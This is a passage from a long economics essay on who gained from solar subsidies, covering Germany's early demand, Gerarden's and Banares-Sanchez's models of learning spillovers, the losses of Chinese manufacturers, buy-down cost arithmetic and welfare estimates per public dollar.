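For a time German demand made panels more expensive for everyone else. Germany bought more than half of the world's panels between 2004 and 2007, and Morris reports that prices hardly moved in those years. Solar companies had been getting their silicon from the computer industry's suppliers, who could not keep up with demand. In 2006 *The Economist* complained that Germany was taking panels that sunnier countries could have put to better use. That was true in the short run, but prices fell steeply once manufacturers had built new factories for silicon, cells and panels, so the countries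 that gained were those that bought later.

### A simulated world without the subsidies

Measuring how much other countries gained requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if Germany had not paid. The economist Todd Gerarden built a model of the solar industry to make that comparison in *Demanding Innovation* (2022). He uses quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 on 15 manufacturers, which together made about 70 percent of the world's conventional panels, and divides the world into four markets: Germany, Japan, the United States and everywhere else.

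He first estimates how buyers respond to prices and subsidies. For each market and quarter,

ln Q = α₀ + αₛ f(S) + αₚ ln P

Here Q is the quantity of panels sold, P is their price and S is the subsidy. The function f is similar to a logarithm but also works for quarters without a subsidy. The number αₚ is the price elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. It is about -2.5 in Germany and between -1.3 and -1.5 in the other markets. High demand can push up the price, so Gerarden uses prices in other markets to isolate price changes caused by manufacturers' costs.

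Next he works out what each manufacturer's panels cost to make, which companies do not publish. He assumes that each company chooses how much to sell in each market to earn the highest profit, given what its competitors sell. The cost of one more watt is then

c = P(1 + s/αₚ)

where s is the company's share of the market. If the price in Germany is $1.00 per watt, a company with a tenth of the market must have a cost of about 96 cents. Companies with lower costs sell more.

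In the model, companies can also innovate. Gerarden measures innovation by the efficiency of a company's panels, because manufacturers report it in the same units and buyers can check it. A more efficient panel needs less material per watt, which lowers costs. Each quarter, a company pays for an improvement if it expects the extra profit to exceed the cost. Companies improved their panels slightly less than once a year, and Gerarden estimates that each improvement cost about $109 million, with a plausible range of $56 million to $202 million. This roughly matches what listed manufacturers spent on research and equipment. When subsidies increase demand, companies profit more from lowering their costs, so they innovate more often.

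Gerarden then removed every country's subsidies to buyers from the model. With production costs left as they were, the world installed 51 percent fewer panels between 2010 and 2015. German and Japanese subsidies each accounted for 24 percent of that reduction, American subsidies for 18 percent, and those elsewhere for 34 percent. When he also let production costs respond to the removal, the world installed 78 percent fewer panels, and prices fell only about a third as far as they really did.

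He also ran a simulation that removed only the German subsidies. In it, companies innovated less and their costs stayed higher. He then calculated how many panels each market would have bought at those higher costs, keeping demand in every market, including Germany, at its subsidised level. This separates the effect of cheaper panels from the direct effect of paying Germans to install them. Of the extra panels bought because German subsidies had led companies to innovate, 86 percent went to other countries. At the start of 2010, most of the extra panels had still gone to Germany.

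He also estimated who would lose if all countries removed their subsidies. The figures cover 2010 to 2029, in 2010 dollars, with later years discounted. He measured buyers' losses as lost consumer surplus.

| What subsidies change | Loss to buyers ($ billion) | Loss to manufacturers ($ billion) | Lost climate benefits ($ billion) | Lost climate and clean-air benefits ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
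| Demand only | 25 | 2.5 | 13 | 47 |
| Demand and panel efficiency | 26 | 2.5 | 13 | 49 |
| Demand and all production costs (preferred case) | 69 | 3.3 | 24 | 90 |

In the model's preferred case, buyers lose about 21 times as much as manufacturers, and they still lose ten times as much when production costs are held fixed. Chinese companies made about two-thirds of the world's panels in these years, but according to the model, they and their competitors kept only a small part of the gains because competition made them pass most of it on to buyers.

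Real manufacturers may have kept even less. In the model, companies never sell below the cost of making one more panel, but many real ones sold at a loss during the price war. Gerarden's figure for manufacturers also leaves out what they spent on innovation.

### How far the results hold

The 86 percent is a share of extra panels, so it doesn't measure how many extra panels there were or how much better off anyone was. Germany bought only about 13 percent of the panels in Gerarden's data, so about 87 percent of all sales were outside Germany anyway. When panels get cheaper everywhere, most of the additional sales will be where most of the customers are. The result confirms that German-funded improvements reached other countries through a world market, but the exact number mostly reflects how small Germany's share of that market had become.

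The data begin in 2010, after the years when Germany dominated demand. A similar calculation for 2004 to 2007 would probably show more of the immediate benefit staying in Germany. But buyers in other countries have continued to benefit from the lower costs, so the share going abroad over the long run could well be higher than 86 percent. The late start also makes the 24 percent figure a poor guide to Germany's role in the early years, when each purchase did more to lower the technology's cost.

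Another weakness is that Gerarden measures only a small part of the fall in costs. Higher efficiency explains 3 to 32 percent of it, depending on how he estimates the link, and his simulations use the lowest, most cautious estimate. His preferred case assumes that subsidies lowered all other costs in the same proportion, and he calls the result "somewhat speculative". The assumption raises the amount that subsidy-driven innovation adds to buyers' gains from $1 billion (see the first two rows of the table) to $44 billion. The 86 percent figure depends less on this assumption, because a smaller effect on costs would reduce the extra sales in every market.

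The other costs probably responded somewhat to demand, because more customers led manufacturers to build larger factories. But the price of refined silicon also fell after the shortage ended, and Chinese manufacturers received their own subsidies. The true figure for buyers is probably between $26 billion and $69 billion, unless the other costs responded to demand more strongly than efficiency did.

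Gerarden's totals also do not subtract the cost of the subsidies, so they cannot show by themselves that the subsidies were worth paying. In the preferred case, buyers, manufacturers and the environment together gain $162 billion from all countries' subsidies. Crediting Germany with 24 percent of that gives about $39 billion, far less than its bill of more than €110 billion. The comparison is crude because the bill includes panels from before 2010 and the 24 percent comes from the simulation with fixed costs.

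The comparison also leaves out most of the growth in solar power since 2015. Gerarden projects demand up to 2029 from the pattern of 2010 to 2015, when the companies in his data sold about 115 gigawatts in six years. The world added more than four times as much in 2025 alone. If German purchases made panels cheap even a year or two earlier, the benefits are much larger than those in his model. He also assumes that solar power replaces natural gas, but the environmental benefits would be considerably larger where it replaces coal. Whether the subsidies were worth their price depends mainly on how much sooner they gave the world cheap panels, which nobody has measured.

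Gerarden removes Germany's subsidies but leaves every other country's in place, although those might also have been different without Germany's. More than fifty countries have adopted tariffs modelled on the German one, according to Pegels and Lütkenhorst. If some of them would not have done so without the example, Gerarden understates Germany's effect. He overstates it if another rich country would have subsidised solar in Germany's place.

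## What China gained and what it contributed

In 2023 China had about 80 percent of the world's capacity to make solar modules and more than 95 percent of its capacity to make the silicon wafers inside them (Gerarden, Reguant and Xu, 2025, *The Role of Industrial Policy in the Renewable Energy Sector*). A large market share does not guarantee a profit, so figures like these do not prove the claim they are used to support, that Germany paid and Chinese manufacturers benefited. China could also gain through jobs, export revenue and cheaper electricity, though Chinese taxpayers paid for some of these gains.

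### Market share without profit

China made 14 percent of the world's solar cells in 2006 and 60 percent in 2013, according to *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation*, a 2020 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. By 2021 China's share was above 80 percent. Even the five largest module makers together made just under half of the world's modules that year, so a buyer who disliked one company's price could easily go to another.

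Six of the biggest Chinese manufacturers lost about CNY25 billion ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). Their results were no better the year before. The 2025 figures can be calculated from the change in each company's losses, which 陆 (2026) gives in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*.

| Company | Loss, January to September 2025 (CNY billion) | Loss, January to September 2026 (CNY billion) | Loss, third quarter of 2026 (CNY billion) |
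|---|---|---|---|
| Tongwei | 5.3 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Longi | 3.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| TCL Zhonghuan | 5.8 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| JA Solar | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Jinko Solar | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Trina Solar | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Total | 26 | 25 | 7 |

Smaller manufacturers are doing badly too. The International Energy Agency found that more than 90 percent of major Chinese solar manufacturers were making net losses (*Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA*, 2026).

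The cause is overcapacity. 魏 (2026) explains in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* that companies began expanding quickly in 2020 and that new factories kept opening after demand growth slowed. In late 2023 the price of polysilicon, the purified silicon that goes into wafers, started to fall, and the prices of wafers, cells and modules followed. Longi has lost money in every quarter since. By the end of October 2026 the industry had about 587,000 tonnes of unsold polysilicon, more than six months' supply.

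Demand at home has also dropped. China installed 111 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, less than half as much as in the same months of 2025. All of the drop came in the first half of the year, and installations in the third quarter were 38 percent higher than a year earlier. The six companies' combined loss also shrank, from about CNY9.3 billion in the second quarter to CNY7 billion in the third. The government hopes to close inefficient factories with compulsory standards for energy use and panel efficiency, which take effect in January 2027. 财新网 nevertheless judged in *部分光伏龙头三季度减亏 但行业供需失衡仍延续* (2026) that the industry was still at the bottom of its cycle.

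Some Chinese solar companies make money. 魏 counted 99 listed companies in the sector, of which 56 made a combined profit of CNY36.1 billion and 43 lost CNY37.1 billion, so together they nearly broke even. The most profitable was Sungrow, which makes inverters. In Germany, too, suppliers of inverters and factory equipment did better than panel makers.

Low prices pass much of the benefit to buyers. Jinko shipped 44.6 gigawatts of modules in the first nine months of 2026, so its loss came to about one US cent per watt. This figure is rough because Jinko also sells batteries, but it illustrates Gerarden's finding that buyers gained far more from cheap panels than manufacturers did. The manufacturers' total gain would also include their profits in better years, including those before the slump of late 2023.

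### Jobs, exports and electricity

A company that loses money still pays its workers and suppliers. *透视光伏行业三季报* (殷, 2026) reports that eight leading manufacturers took in about CNY257 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and lost CNY28 billion. Their costs were therefore about CNY285 billion, and much of that was income for people in China. How much the country gained depends on what those people would have earned in other work. A city government may not care much about that comparison, because Chinese officials' careers depend partly on local growth, and a solar factory adds to it even if it never makes a profit.

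Falling prices reduced what China earned from solar exports. In the years after the financial crisis, the value of those exports fell much more than the number of panels shipped. European governments were cutting their subsidies at the time, and Western tariffs also hurt sales.

Manufacturers can still earn well abroad if they have a better product. Aiko makes panels with all the electrical contacts on the back, and foreign buyers pay 10 to 50 percent more for them than for standard panels. Aiko was the only one of the eight companies to make a profit in the third quarter of 2026, and that profit was only CNY45 million.

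Chinese electricity users have benefited too, mostly since the country began installing panels in large numbers. In 2022 a complete solar system cost an average of $0.72 per watt in China, compared with about $0.77 in Italy and Spain and $1.12 in the United States. *Tech driven Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 study of Chinese cities, links new solar capacity to lower electricity prices, fewer power cuts and more new businesses, especially in industries that use a lot of electricity. A city gets these benefits by installing panels, wherever they were made, so in principle a country with no solar factories could get them too.

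### Cities that subsidised solar and cities that did not

City governments provided much of the early support for China's solar factories. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) identifies 78 city subsidies for solar power in a database of Chinese laws and regulations, the first from 2007. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted at least one. Some subsidies paid for production, such as Hefei's 2018 offer to cover 12 percent of the cost of a new production line. Others paid for research, such as Guilin's 10,000-yuan award for companies that set up a certified research centre. The most common kind rewarded people for installing panels.

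Cities that subsidise solar may differ from those that do not, perhaps because they already have a promising company. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues therefore built a comparison group for the cities that started in each year. They took cities that never had a subsidy and weighted them so that their solar industries had developed along a parallel path before the subsidies began. The effect of the subsidies is then

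effect = (S₂ - S₁) - (C₂ - C₁)

where S is the result in the subsidising cities, C is the result in the comparison group, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. If patents rose by 12 a year in the subsidising cities and by 4 in the comparison group, the subsidies would get credit for 8.

Solar companies in the subsidising cities filed 64 percent more patents than they would have without the subsidies. For a city with the average number of patents, that means about 21.5 a year instead of 13.1. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of about 11 to 143 percent. The number of solar companies rose by about a fifth, and revenue, production capacity and exports also grew. The effects lasted for at least 13 years.

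More patents do not always mean more useful inventions, particularly in China, where patents are easier to get than in Europe or the United States. But the increase was about as large when Banares-Sanchez and colleagues weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it. They found no clear effect on design patents, which are usually worth little. Companies also filed more patents for improvements to the manufacturing process, which suggests they learned from producing more.

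Production subsidies raised patenting by about 139 percent, and production and research subsidies together raised it by about 189 percent. Subsidies for installing panels had a much smaller effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A city that pays its residents to install panels does not necessarily help its own factories, because the residents can buy panels from another city. Germany had the same problem on a larger scale, because its subsidized buyers could choose panels made in other countries.

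### How learning spread between cities

A comparison between cities cannot show what the subsidies did for China as a whole. A city gains more than the country does if its subsidised factory takes customers from a factory elsewhere in China, but less if companies elsewhere in China learn from that factory.

In slides from July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that in cities next to a city with a subsidy, solar patents rose by about 45 percent and solar companies' revenue by about 85 percent, so neighbours seem to have gained more from learning than they lost in sales. Individual companies also produced more after other solar companies in their province had filed more patents, even allowing for their own patents, workers and equipment. Neither result rules out that companies in distant provinces lost business.

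To estimate the national effect, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model of China's cities in which companies decide whether to enter the industry, whether to innovate and how much to sell. A solar company's cost of making one more unit is proportional to

p / (kgz)

Here z is the company's own productivity, and p is the share of the cost left after any production subsidy, which is 0.84 in a city that pays one. If the company pays to innovate, g is 1.058, which lowers its cost by about 5.5 percent. Otherwise g is 1. The last factor, k, is the knowledge common to all solar companies, and it rises with the proportion of them that innovated the year before. When a company in one city innovates, it therefore lowers costs for companies in every other city a year later, but they do not pay it for this. As a result, companies innovate too little, which is an argument for subsidising research.

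Banares-Sanchez and colleagues set the model to match China's industry before 2007 and chose subsidy sizes that roughly reproduced the effects they had measured in the cities. They then ran it without the subsidies. In the model, city subsidies explain 45 percent of the growth in innovation up to 2020, 38 percent of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in price.

In the model, the price of solar equipment falls by 50 percent between 2006 and 2020 with the subsidies and by 25 percent without them. The real price of modules fell by 91 percent between 2004 and 2019. The subsidies therefore account for half of the fall in the model, which is much smaller than the actual fall, and the model does not establish how much they contributed to the rest. In their conclusion, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that the subsidies contributed almost two-fifths of the worldwide fall in cost.

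China's share and Germany's share need not add up to 100 percent, because the same fall in price can depend on both the factories and their customers. The simulation of China's city subsidies removes them but keeps foreign demand, including the demand that foreign governments paid for. Gerarden's simulation removes the payments to buyers but keeps China's support for its factories.

### What the $1.65 counts

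Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that each dollar of subsidy brought China about $1.65 in benefits, excluding environmental gains. In a March 2026 summary, they describe this as a welfare gain from cheaper energy and higher exports. The calculation in the full paper is narrower. It subtracts the revenue that coal companies lost from the extra revenue of solar manufacturers, then divides the result by the cost of the subsidies.

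Banares-Sanchez and colleagues count revenue rather than profit because companies spend most of it on labour, machinery and materials in China. That is reasonable if the workers would otherwise have been unemployed. If they would have found other jobs, the country gained only the difference between what they produced in the solar industry and what they would have produced elsewhere. Some of the revenue also came from Chinese buyers, for whom it was a cost. The $1.65 therefore probably overstates China's net gain from the industry itself, and manufacturers could still have lost money.

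The study measures the benefit to electricity users separately. The subsidies raised the value people in China got from their energy spending by 12 percent. Energy makes up about 12 percent of spending in China, so the gain is worth about 1.4 percent of total consumption. Other economists have estimated that joining the World Trade Organization, which opened foreign markets to Chinese exporters, was worth 1.5 to 3 percent to China.

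When Banares-Sanchez and colleagues add the value of lower carbon emissions, the benefit rises from $1.65 to $3.24 per dollar. Most of that increase goes to people outside China, because estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide normally include damage all over the world.

The return depended heavily on the kind of subsidy. With the same budget, subsidizing only production would have returned $1.69 per dollar and subsidizing only installation $1.04, mainly because production subsidies brought in more export revenue. A policy that paid enough for every solar company to innovate, and split the rest between production and installation, would have returned $5.24 per dollar.

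That last result depends on how freely companies learn from one another. When Banares-Sanchez and colleagues halved the strength of this learning in the model, electricity users' gain from the research-heavy policy fell from 52 to 27 percent, while their gain from the subsidies that cities actually paid hardly changed. The case for more research spending is therefore less certain than the finding that these subsidies helped electricity users.

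The cities paid much less than German electricity customers. The model estimates their subsidies at about 3 billion yuan in 2010, or roughly €330 million at that year's exchange rate, while German solar support cost a net €4.5 billion. Companies' reports suggest a lower figure for the cities, 2 billion yuan. Neither estimate of the cities' subsidies includes China's national subsidies for installing panels. Still, the difference helps explain how Chinese cities could gain more than they spent. They paid to expand factories, while customers elsewhere paid for most of the panels.

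### Innovation outside China

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues write in their summary that whether the rest of the world gained is "an open question", and they list it as a next step in their slides. Foreign companies may have learned from Chinese ones, as companies in neighbouring Chinese cities did, but Chinese competition may also have driven foreign companies out of business before they could develop something better.

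ITIF argues that the second effect was serious. In the mid-2000s, companies in several countries were working on thin-film panels, which use a thin layer of material instead of silicon wafers. These panels were less efficient than ordinary ones, but developers expected them to become much cheaper. Five American start-ups each raised at least $100 million in a single funding round in 2007 or 2008. Thin film passed 10 percent of the market in 2007, and some analysts expected it to reach 25 or 30 percent within five years.

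Then the price of ordinary silicon panels collapsed. ITIF blames Chinese subsidies for creating more competitors than the market could support. Unprofitable companies could not pay for research, and investors stopped funding technologies that needed years to catch up. Patenting fell steeply, as did the share of revenue that companies spent on research. ITIF accepts that Chinese manufacturers made important improvements to production, but it thinks the world may have missed out on better kinds of panel.

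Nobody can know what panels the failed companies would have made. ITIF itself points out that investors are often wrong about new technologies and that old ones can keep improving. Silicon improved faster than expected. A 2019 American research roadmap projected that silicon modules would reach 24 cents per watt between 2030 and 2040, but by 2023 they already cost about 26 cents per watt to make. Thin film would have had to become very cheap to beat that. A different technology might still have used less land or been easier to put on walls and windows, so ITIF's worry about lost variety is harder to dismiss than its worry about cost.

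Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, tested whether Chinese competition reduced innovation. They compared companies outside China that sold in the same countries as Chinese exporters with companies that mostly sold elsewhere. Since they had no sales figures for each company and country, they used patents, because companies usually pay for a patent only where they expect to sell. Each company's exposure to Chinese competition is

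exposure = Σ (wₙ × vₙ)

where wₙ is the importance of country n to the company, vₙ is the importance of that country to Chinese companies, and the sum covers every country except China. A company that patents mainly in the United States, a major market for Chinese companies, has a high exposure. One that patents mainly in Switzerland has a low one.

The more exposed companies later filed fewer solar patents than less exposed ones, and the gap widened over time. Gentile and colleagues call the draft preliminary and ask readers not to cite its numbers, but the direction of the result supports ITIF's argument. They also say China is unlikely to be the only cause of the decline in solar patents elsewhere, and mention the growth of shale gas as another. The comparison is more convincing than a fall in patents alone, because a worldwide change that affected all companies equally would not produce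 a gap between them. It cannot show how much innovation the world lost overall, since Chinese companies were filing more patents at the same time.

Gentile and colleagues use a second model, of China and the United States, to study how Chinese subsidies affect the use of solar power. In the model, the subsidies speed up its use at first but can slow it in the long run, because they move research from the United States to China, where researchers are less productive. This result depends on the productivity gap lasting. They see no reason to think that research productivity has stayed the same, and are working on a version of the model in which it changes.

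There is good evidence that China's solar research has improved. Chinese teams set no world records for solar cell efficiency before 2005 and now set almost half of them, according to Banares-Sanchez and colleagues. If China has caught up, moving research there reduces global innovation much less than the model suggests. Chinese competition probably reduced solar innovation in other countries, but it is much less clear whether it reduced innovation worldwide.

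### Was China a free rider?

China's solar industry began as an export business supported mainly by local government investment, as Nahm describes. Until 2009, China benefited from German and Spanish subsidies without paying for similar ones at home, which looks like free-riding.

China may simply have received a spillover from Germany's subsidies rather than taken a free ride on them. It was much poorer than Germany in 2004 and probably would not have bought large numbers of panels at the prices of the time, even if Germany had bought none. The best evidence of free riding is that China's central and provincial governments began paying for panels at home when foreign demand weakened after the financial crisis, so they were evidently willing to support demand once other countries no longer provided enough. By then, though, panels were cheaper, China was richer, and it had factories to save,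 so this does not show that it would have paid in 2004.

"Free rider" is a poor description of China from 2007 onwards, when Chinese cities began to subsidise production. Part of that money went to foreign buyers through lower prices. In the model by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, spending the whole budget on production helps Chinese electricity users less than spending it on installation, because many of the panels are exported. Whether a country free-rides depends on what it contributes, not on its motives. Chinese city officials wanted growth rather than cheap panels for foreigners, but Germany also hoped to build an industry.

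China then became the largest buyer as well. It passed the European Union in total solar capacity by 2017, and in 2023 it installed 217 gigawatts, about as much as the rest of the world combined. Each of these gigawatts lowered costs far less than one of Germany's early gigawatts had, but China installed many more. With a 20 percent learning rate and roughly 1,000 gigawatts already in place, 217 more would lower the cost of modules by about 6 percent, or about 3 percent if purchases cause only half of the decline.

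ITIF accuses China of paying so much that companies elsewhere could not compete, which is almost the opposite of free-riding. Both complaints could be true of different years, but a free-rider should pay more, while a government that floods the market should pay less or spend the money differently. China helped pay for cheap panels for most of the period since 2007, and its taxpayers, lenders and shareholders are still bearing part of the cost.

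## When a country gains by paying alone

A government that considers only its own country's interest should subsidise an immature technology if the country's gain (B1) will exceed the cost of the subsidy (C). This is Barrett's condition for a single best effort. For a technology on a learning curve, C is the buy-down cost, which can be calculated from the curve's formula.

### Calculating the buy-down cost

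An imaginary solar panel costs $4 per watt when the world has made 1 gigawatt of it. The established alternative costs $1 per watt, and the learning rate is 20 percent. A buyer who pays $4 overpays by $3 per watt, and a later buyer who pays $2.50 overpays by $1.50. The buy-down cost is the sum of these overpayments. On a graph of cost against cumulative production, it is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at $1.

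The curve is c = 4K^(-b), with K in gigawatts and b equal to 0.322. The cost reaches $1 when K^b equals 4, so

K = 4^(1/0.322) ≈ 74 gigawatts

Adding up the overpayments between 1 and 74 gigawatts gives

buy-down cost = ∫ (4K^(-b) - 1) dK = [4/(1 - b)] × (74^(1-b) - 1) - (74 - 1) ≈ 30

A gigawatt at $1 per watt costs $1 billion. Buyers spend about $103 billion on the new panels, which is about $30 billion more than the $73 billion the same capacity of the alternative would have cost them.

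| Cumulative production (gigawatts) | Cost per watt at the end of the step | Overpayment during the step ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | $3.20 | 2.5 |
| 2 to 4 | $2.56 | 3.7 |
| 4 to 8 | $2.05 | 5.1 |
| 8 to 16 | $1.64 | 6.5 |
| 16 to 32 | $1.31 | 7.2 |
| 32 to 64 | $1.05 | 5.1 |
| 64 to 74 | $1.00 | 0.2 |

Buyers overpay the most per watt for the earliest panels, but the doubling from 16 to 32 gigawatts costs the most in total. By then they overpay by only 31 to 64 cents per watt, but they buy 16 gigawatts.

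Small changes in the assumptions change the buy-down cost a lot. At a 25 percent learning rate, the new panel catches up at 28 gigawatts and the buy-down cost is $14 billion. At 15 percent, it catches up at 370 gigawatts and the cost is $109 billion. If the panel can never cost less than 50 cents per watt, and a 20 percent learning rate applies only to the rest of its cost, the buy-down cost is about $95 billion. A carbon tax that raises the price of the alternative to $1.25 cuts the buy-down cost from the original $30 billion to $17 billion.

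A government has to decide whether to pay before it knows these numbers. Newbery (2017), in *How to judge whether supporting solar PV is justified*, cites a survey in which estimates of the solar learning rate range from 10 to 47 percent and average 23 percent.

The calculation also assumes that purchases cause the whole fall in cost. If part of the fall comes with time, as in the wartime data, a country that waits gets that part free.

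### What the country gets back

Buyers start saving money only once further purchases push the new panel's cost below $1 per watt, which is what the alternative costs. If the learning rate holds until the world has made 1,000 gigawatts, the panel will cost 43 cents per watt, and buyers will have saved almost $400 billion compared with paying $1. A country that buys a tenth of those panels saves about $40 billion, more than the buy-down cost. A country that buys a twentieth saves $20 billion, so it would lose $10 billion by paying the buy-down cost alone.

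A country therefore gains by paying alone if

s × W > C

where W is the benefit to the whole world, s is the country's share of it and C is the buy-down cost. In the example, s has to be more than about 7.6 percent. A country can also gain from cleaner air, a milder climate or factories that export, and all of these belong in its share.

W should include only benefits that the world would not have had anyway. If another country would have paid five years later, the first country's spending only makes panels cheap five years sooner, which is worth much less than if they would otherwise never have become cheap. Discounting lowers W further, because the overpayments come first and most of the savings come many years later.

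### Two countries

Now suppose that only two countries, A and B, are rich enough to consider paying the $30 billion.

| Gain to A ($ billion) | Gain to B ($ billion) | A's net gain if it pays alone | B's net gain if it pays alone | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | -10 | -10 | Neither pays |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | -20 | A pays |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | Each waits for the other |

If each country gains $20 billion, neither will pay the $30 billion cost alone, even though together they would gain $40 billion. Splitting the cost would leave each $5 billion better off, but they need an agreement to do that.

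If spending $30 billion would gain A $40 billion and B $10 billion, A pays and B gets its $10 billion for nothing. B is not free-riding, because it would never have paid $30 billion to gain $10 billion. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to provide it alone. He expected the members with the most at stake to carry more than their share of the cost, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He also expected even privileged groups to end up with too little of the good, because the large member stops paying once any more would cost it more than it gains.

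If each country gains $40 billion, either would come out ahead by paying alone, but each would rather the other paid. A ends up with $10 billion if it pays and $40 billion if B pays. At a discount rate of 5 percent, delaying the $10 billion gain by a year costs A about $0.5 billion. But if B starts paying during that year, A saves $30 billion. So A should expect to gain by waiting another year if it sees more than about a 2 percent chance that B will start in that time.

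B can make the same calculation. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. In its symmetric solution, both countries follow the same plan and neither can do better by changing it. Each has about a 1.7 percent chance of starting to pay in a given year, so on average 30 years pass before either does. The pair with the most to gain may therefore wait decades, while a pair with one large and one small beneficiary starts at once. In another solution, A convinces B that A will never pay, so B should pay immediately. Both governments therefore have a reason to seem less interested than they are.

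Real governments can also pay for part of the learning curve and stop. In the example where each country gains $20 billion, suppose A spends $11 billion to take production to 8 gigawatts. Finishing then costs only another $19 billion, so either country would gain by doing it alone. If B finishes, A ends up $9 billion ahead. But B may wait too, because A also has a reason to finish. Germany and China did something similar when China took over as the largest buyer, although there is no sign that Germany planned it.

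### How large a subsidy the world can justify

In *Evaluating the case for supporting renewable electricity*, Newbery imagines a planner for the whole world who puts solar panels wherever they are worth most and counts everyone's gains equally. The planner must decide how much to pay for one more kilowatt of panels today, beyond the value of the electricity and the avoided emissions.

That extra kilowatt raises cumulative production in every later year, so every later panel is slightly cheaper. Newbery multiplies the saving per panel by the number of panels the world will buy each year, then discounts these yearly savings and adds them up. The total is the largest subsidy that learning can justify. The actual subsidy may be smaller, and he suggests using auctions to find the lowest one that investors will accept.

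Newbery gives a simple version for production that grows at a steady rate:

B/c = (1 - φ) × (1 - e^(-(bg + r)T)) / (1 + r/(bg))

Here B is the saving to later buyers and c is what the extra kilowatt costs today. φ is the share of today's cost that learning cannot remove, g is the yearly growth of cumulative production, r is the discount rate and T is the number of years of savings he counts. He uses a learning rate of 22 percent, which makes b 0.358, and sets φ at 25 percent, g at 15 percent, r at 3 percent and T at 25 years. B/c is then 0.75 × 0.877 / 1.56, or 42 percent. For every $100 spent on solar power, later buyers save $42 through lower prices.

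The 2018 paper adds that the best sites fill up first and that growth slows once the market is saturated. Newbery also stops counting savings after 20 or 25 years, assuming other low-carbon technologies would have caught up by then.

| | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per kilowatt in 2015 | $1,050 | $1,560 |
| Learning rate | 18 or 22% | 7 or 12% |
| Growth per year | 15 or 25% | 8 or 12% |
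| Lowest possible cost, as a share of the 2015 cost | 15 or 25% | 30% |
| Largest justified learning subsidy, as a share of cost | 34 to 51% | 9 to 21% |
| World benefit per dollar invested | $1.18 to $1.75 | $0.94 to $1.18 |

The last row tests separately whether the technology will ever be worth using, since otherwise there is no point in making it cheaper. Solar passes in every case. Wind fails when Newbery combines the low learning rate with fast growth, but passes when the world builds more slowly. He had initially hypothesized that the world should always build as fast as it can. That held for most of the solar cases, but not for wind, because the world had already built so much that doubling it again was very expensive and lowered the cost only a little.

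The discount rate also matters a great deal. In his main solar case, the world gains $1.58 per dollar at 3 percent but only $1.02 at 8 percent. A government that is short of money or expects to lose the next election may act as if its discount rate were 8 percent or higher.

A national government that counted only the benefit to its own future buyers could justify a much smaller subsidy. Newbery puts the justified learning subsidy for solar in 2015 at about $470 per kilowatt. According to his data, Germany installed about 3 percent of the world's new panels that year. If it kept that share, German buyers would receive about $15 of the benefit, and buyers elsewhere would receive the rest. On that basis, Germany could justify a learning subsidy of about 1.5 percent of the cost.

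Newbery also estimates how much each country's panels were worth to later buyers worldwide. Germany's panels account for about $29 billion up to 2015, or 21 percent of the world total, followed by China's with $24 billion and Japan's with $19 billion. Germany's bill for the panels it installed by 2015 was more than €110 billion, so the value of learning would have to be more than four times Newbery's estimate to cover the bill alone.

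Newbery's $29 billion estimate is probably too low, because he underestimates what panels cost in the early years and values everything installed before 2010 at the 2010 rate, even though earlier panels did more to lower costs. But he attributes the whole fall in cost to cumulative production, which pushes the estimate up. The estimate also leaves out avoided emissions.

### How much of the benefit stays in the United States

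In *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change* (2024), Hahn, Hendren and colleagues estimate the benefit per dollar of public money from 96 American policies. They add up what everyone affected would be willing to pay for a policy's effects and divide by its net cost to the government, including changes in tax revenue and in spending on other subsidies. To make the policies comparable, they treat each one as if the government had applied it nationwide in 2020.

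The model uses a learning rate of about 20 percent for solar. A subsidised purchase today moves the world slightly further along the model's learning curve, so later buyers get each price cut a little sooner. Those buyers save money, and because panels are cheaper they install more of them, which reduces pollution. The average effects of each dollar of government subsidy for home solar panels are as follows:

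| Effect | Value ($) |
|---|---|
| Subsidy received by buyers and installers | 1.11 |
| Less pollution thanks to the subsidised panels | 1.55 |
| Lower prices for later buyers | 1.64 |
| Less pollution because later buyers install more | 2.28 |
| Lost profits of electricity companies | -0.21 |
| Total benefit | 6.36 |
| Net cost to the government | 1.65 |

The net cost is more than a dollar mainly because people who decide to install panels also claim subsidies that already existed. Dividing the total benefit by the net cost gives $3.86 per public dollar. Without the two effects of learning, the figure is $1.45.

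Both figures count benefits to people worldwide. When Hahn and colleagues count only people in the United States, the return with learning falls from $3.86 to $1.18, so less than a third of the benefit stays in the country that pays. The return falls mainly because Americans receive only about 13 percent of the benefit of lower carbon emissions. Buyers abroad must also gain a good deal from lower panel prices in this estimate, because the subsidy and the price savings alone would exceed $1.18 if Americans received all of both.

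More than half of the $1.18 is the subsidy itself, which passes from American taxpayers to American buyers and installers. Whether $1.18 is enough depends on how the government raises the money. Including the tax's effect on people's behavior, raising a dollar through income tax costs taxpayers between $1 and $2, depending on who pays. Raising a dollar through petrol tax costs society only 67 cents, because people drive less, which reduces pollution, congestion and accidents. A government that cared only about Americans could justify funding solar subsidies with a petrol tax, but probably not with higher taxes on top earners. If it cared about people in other countries too, it could justify either.

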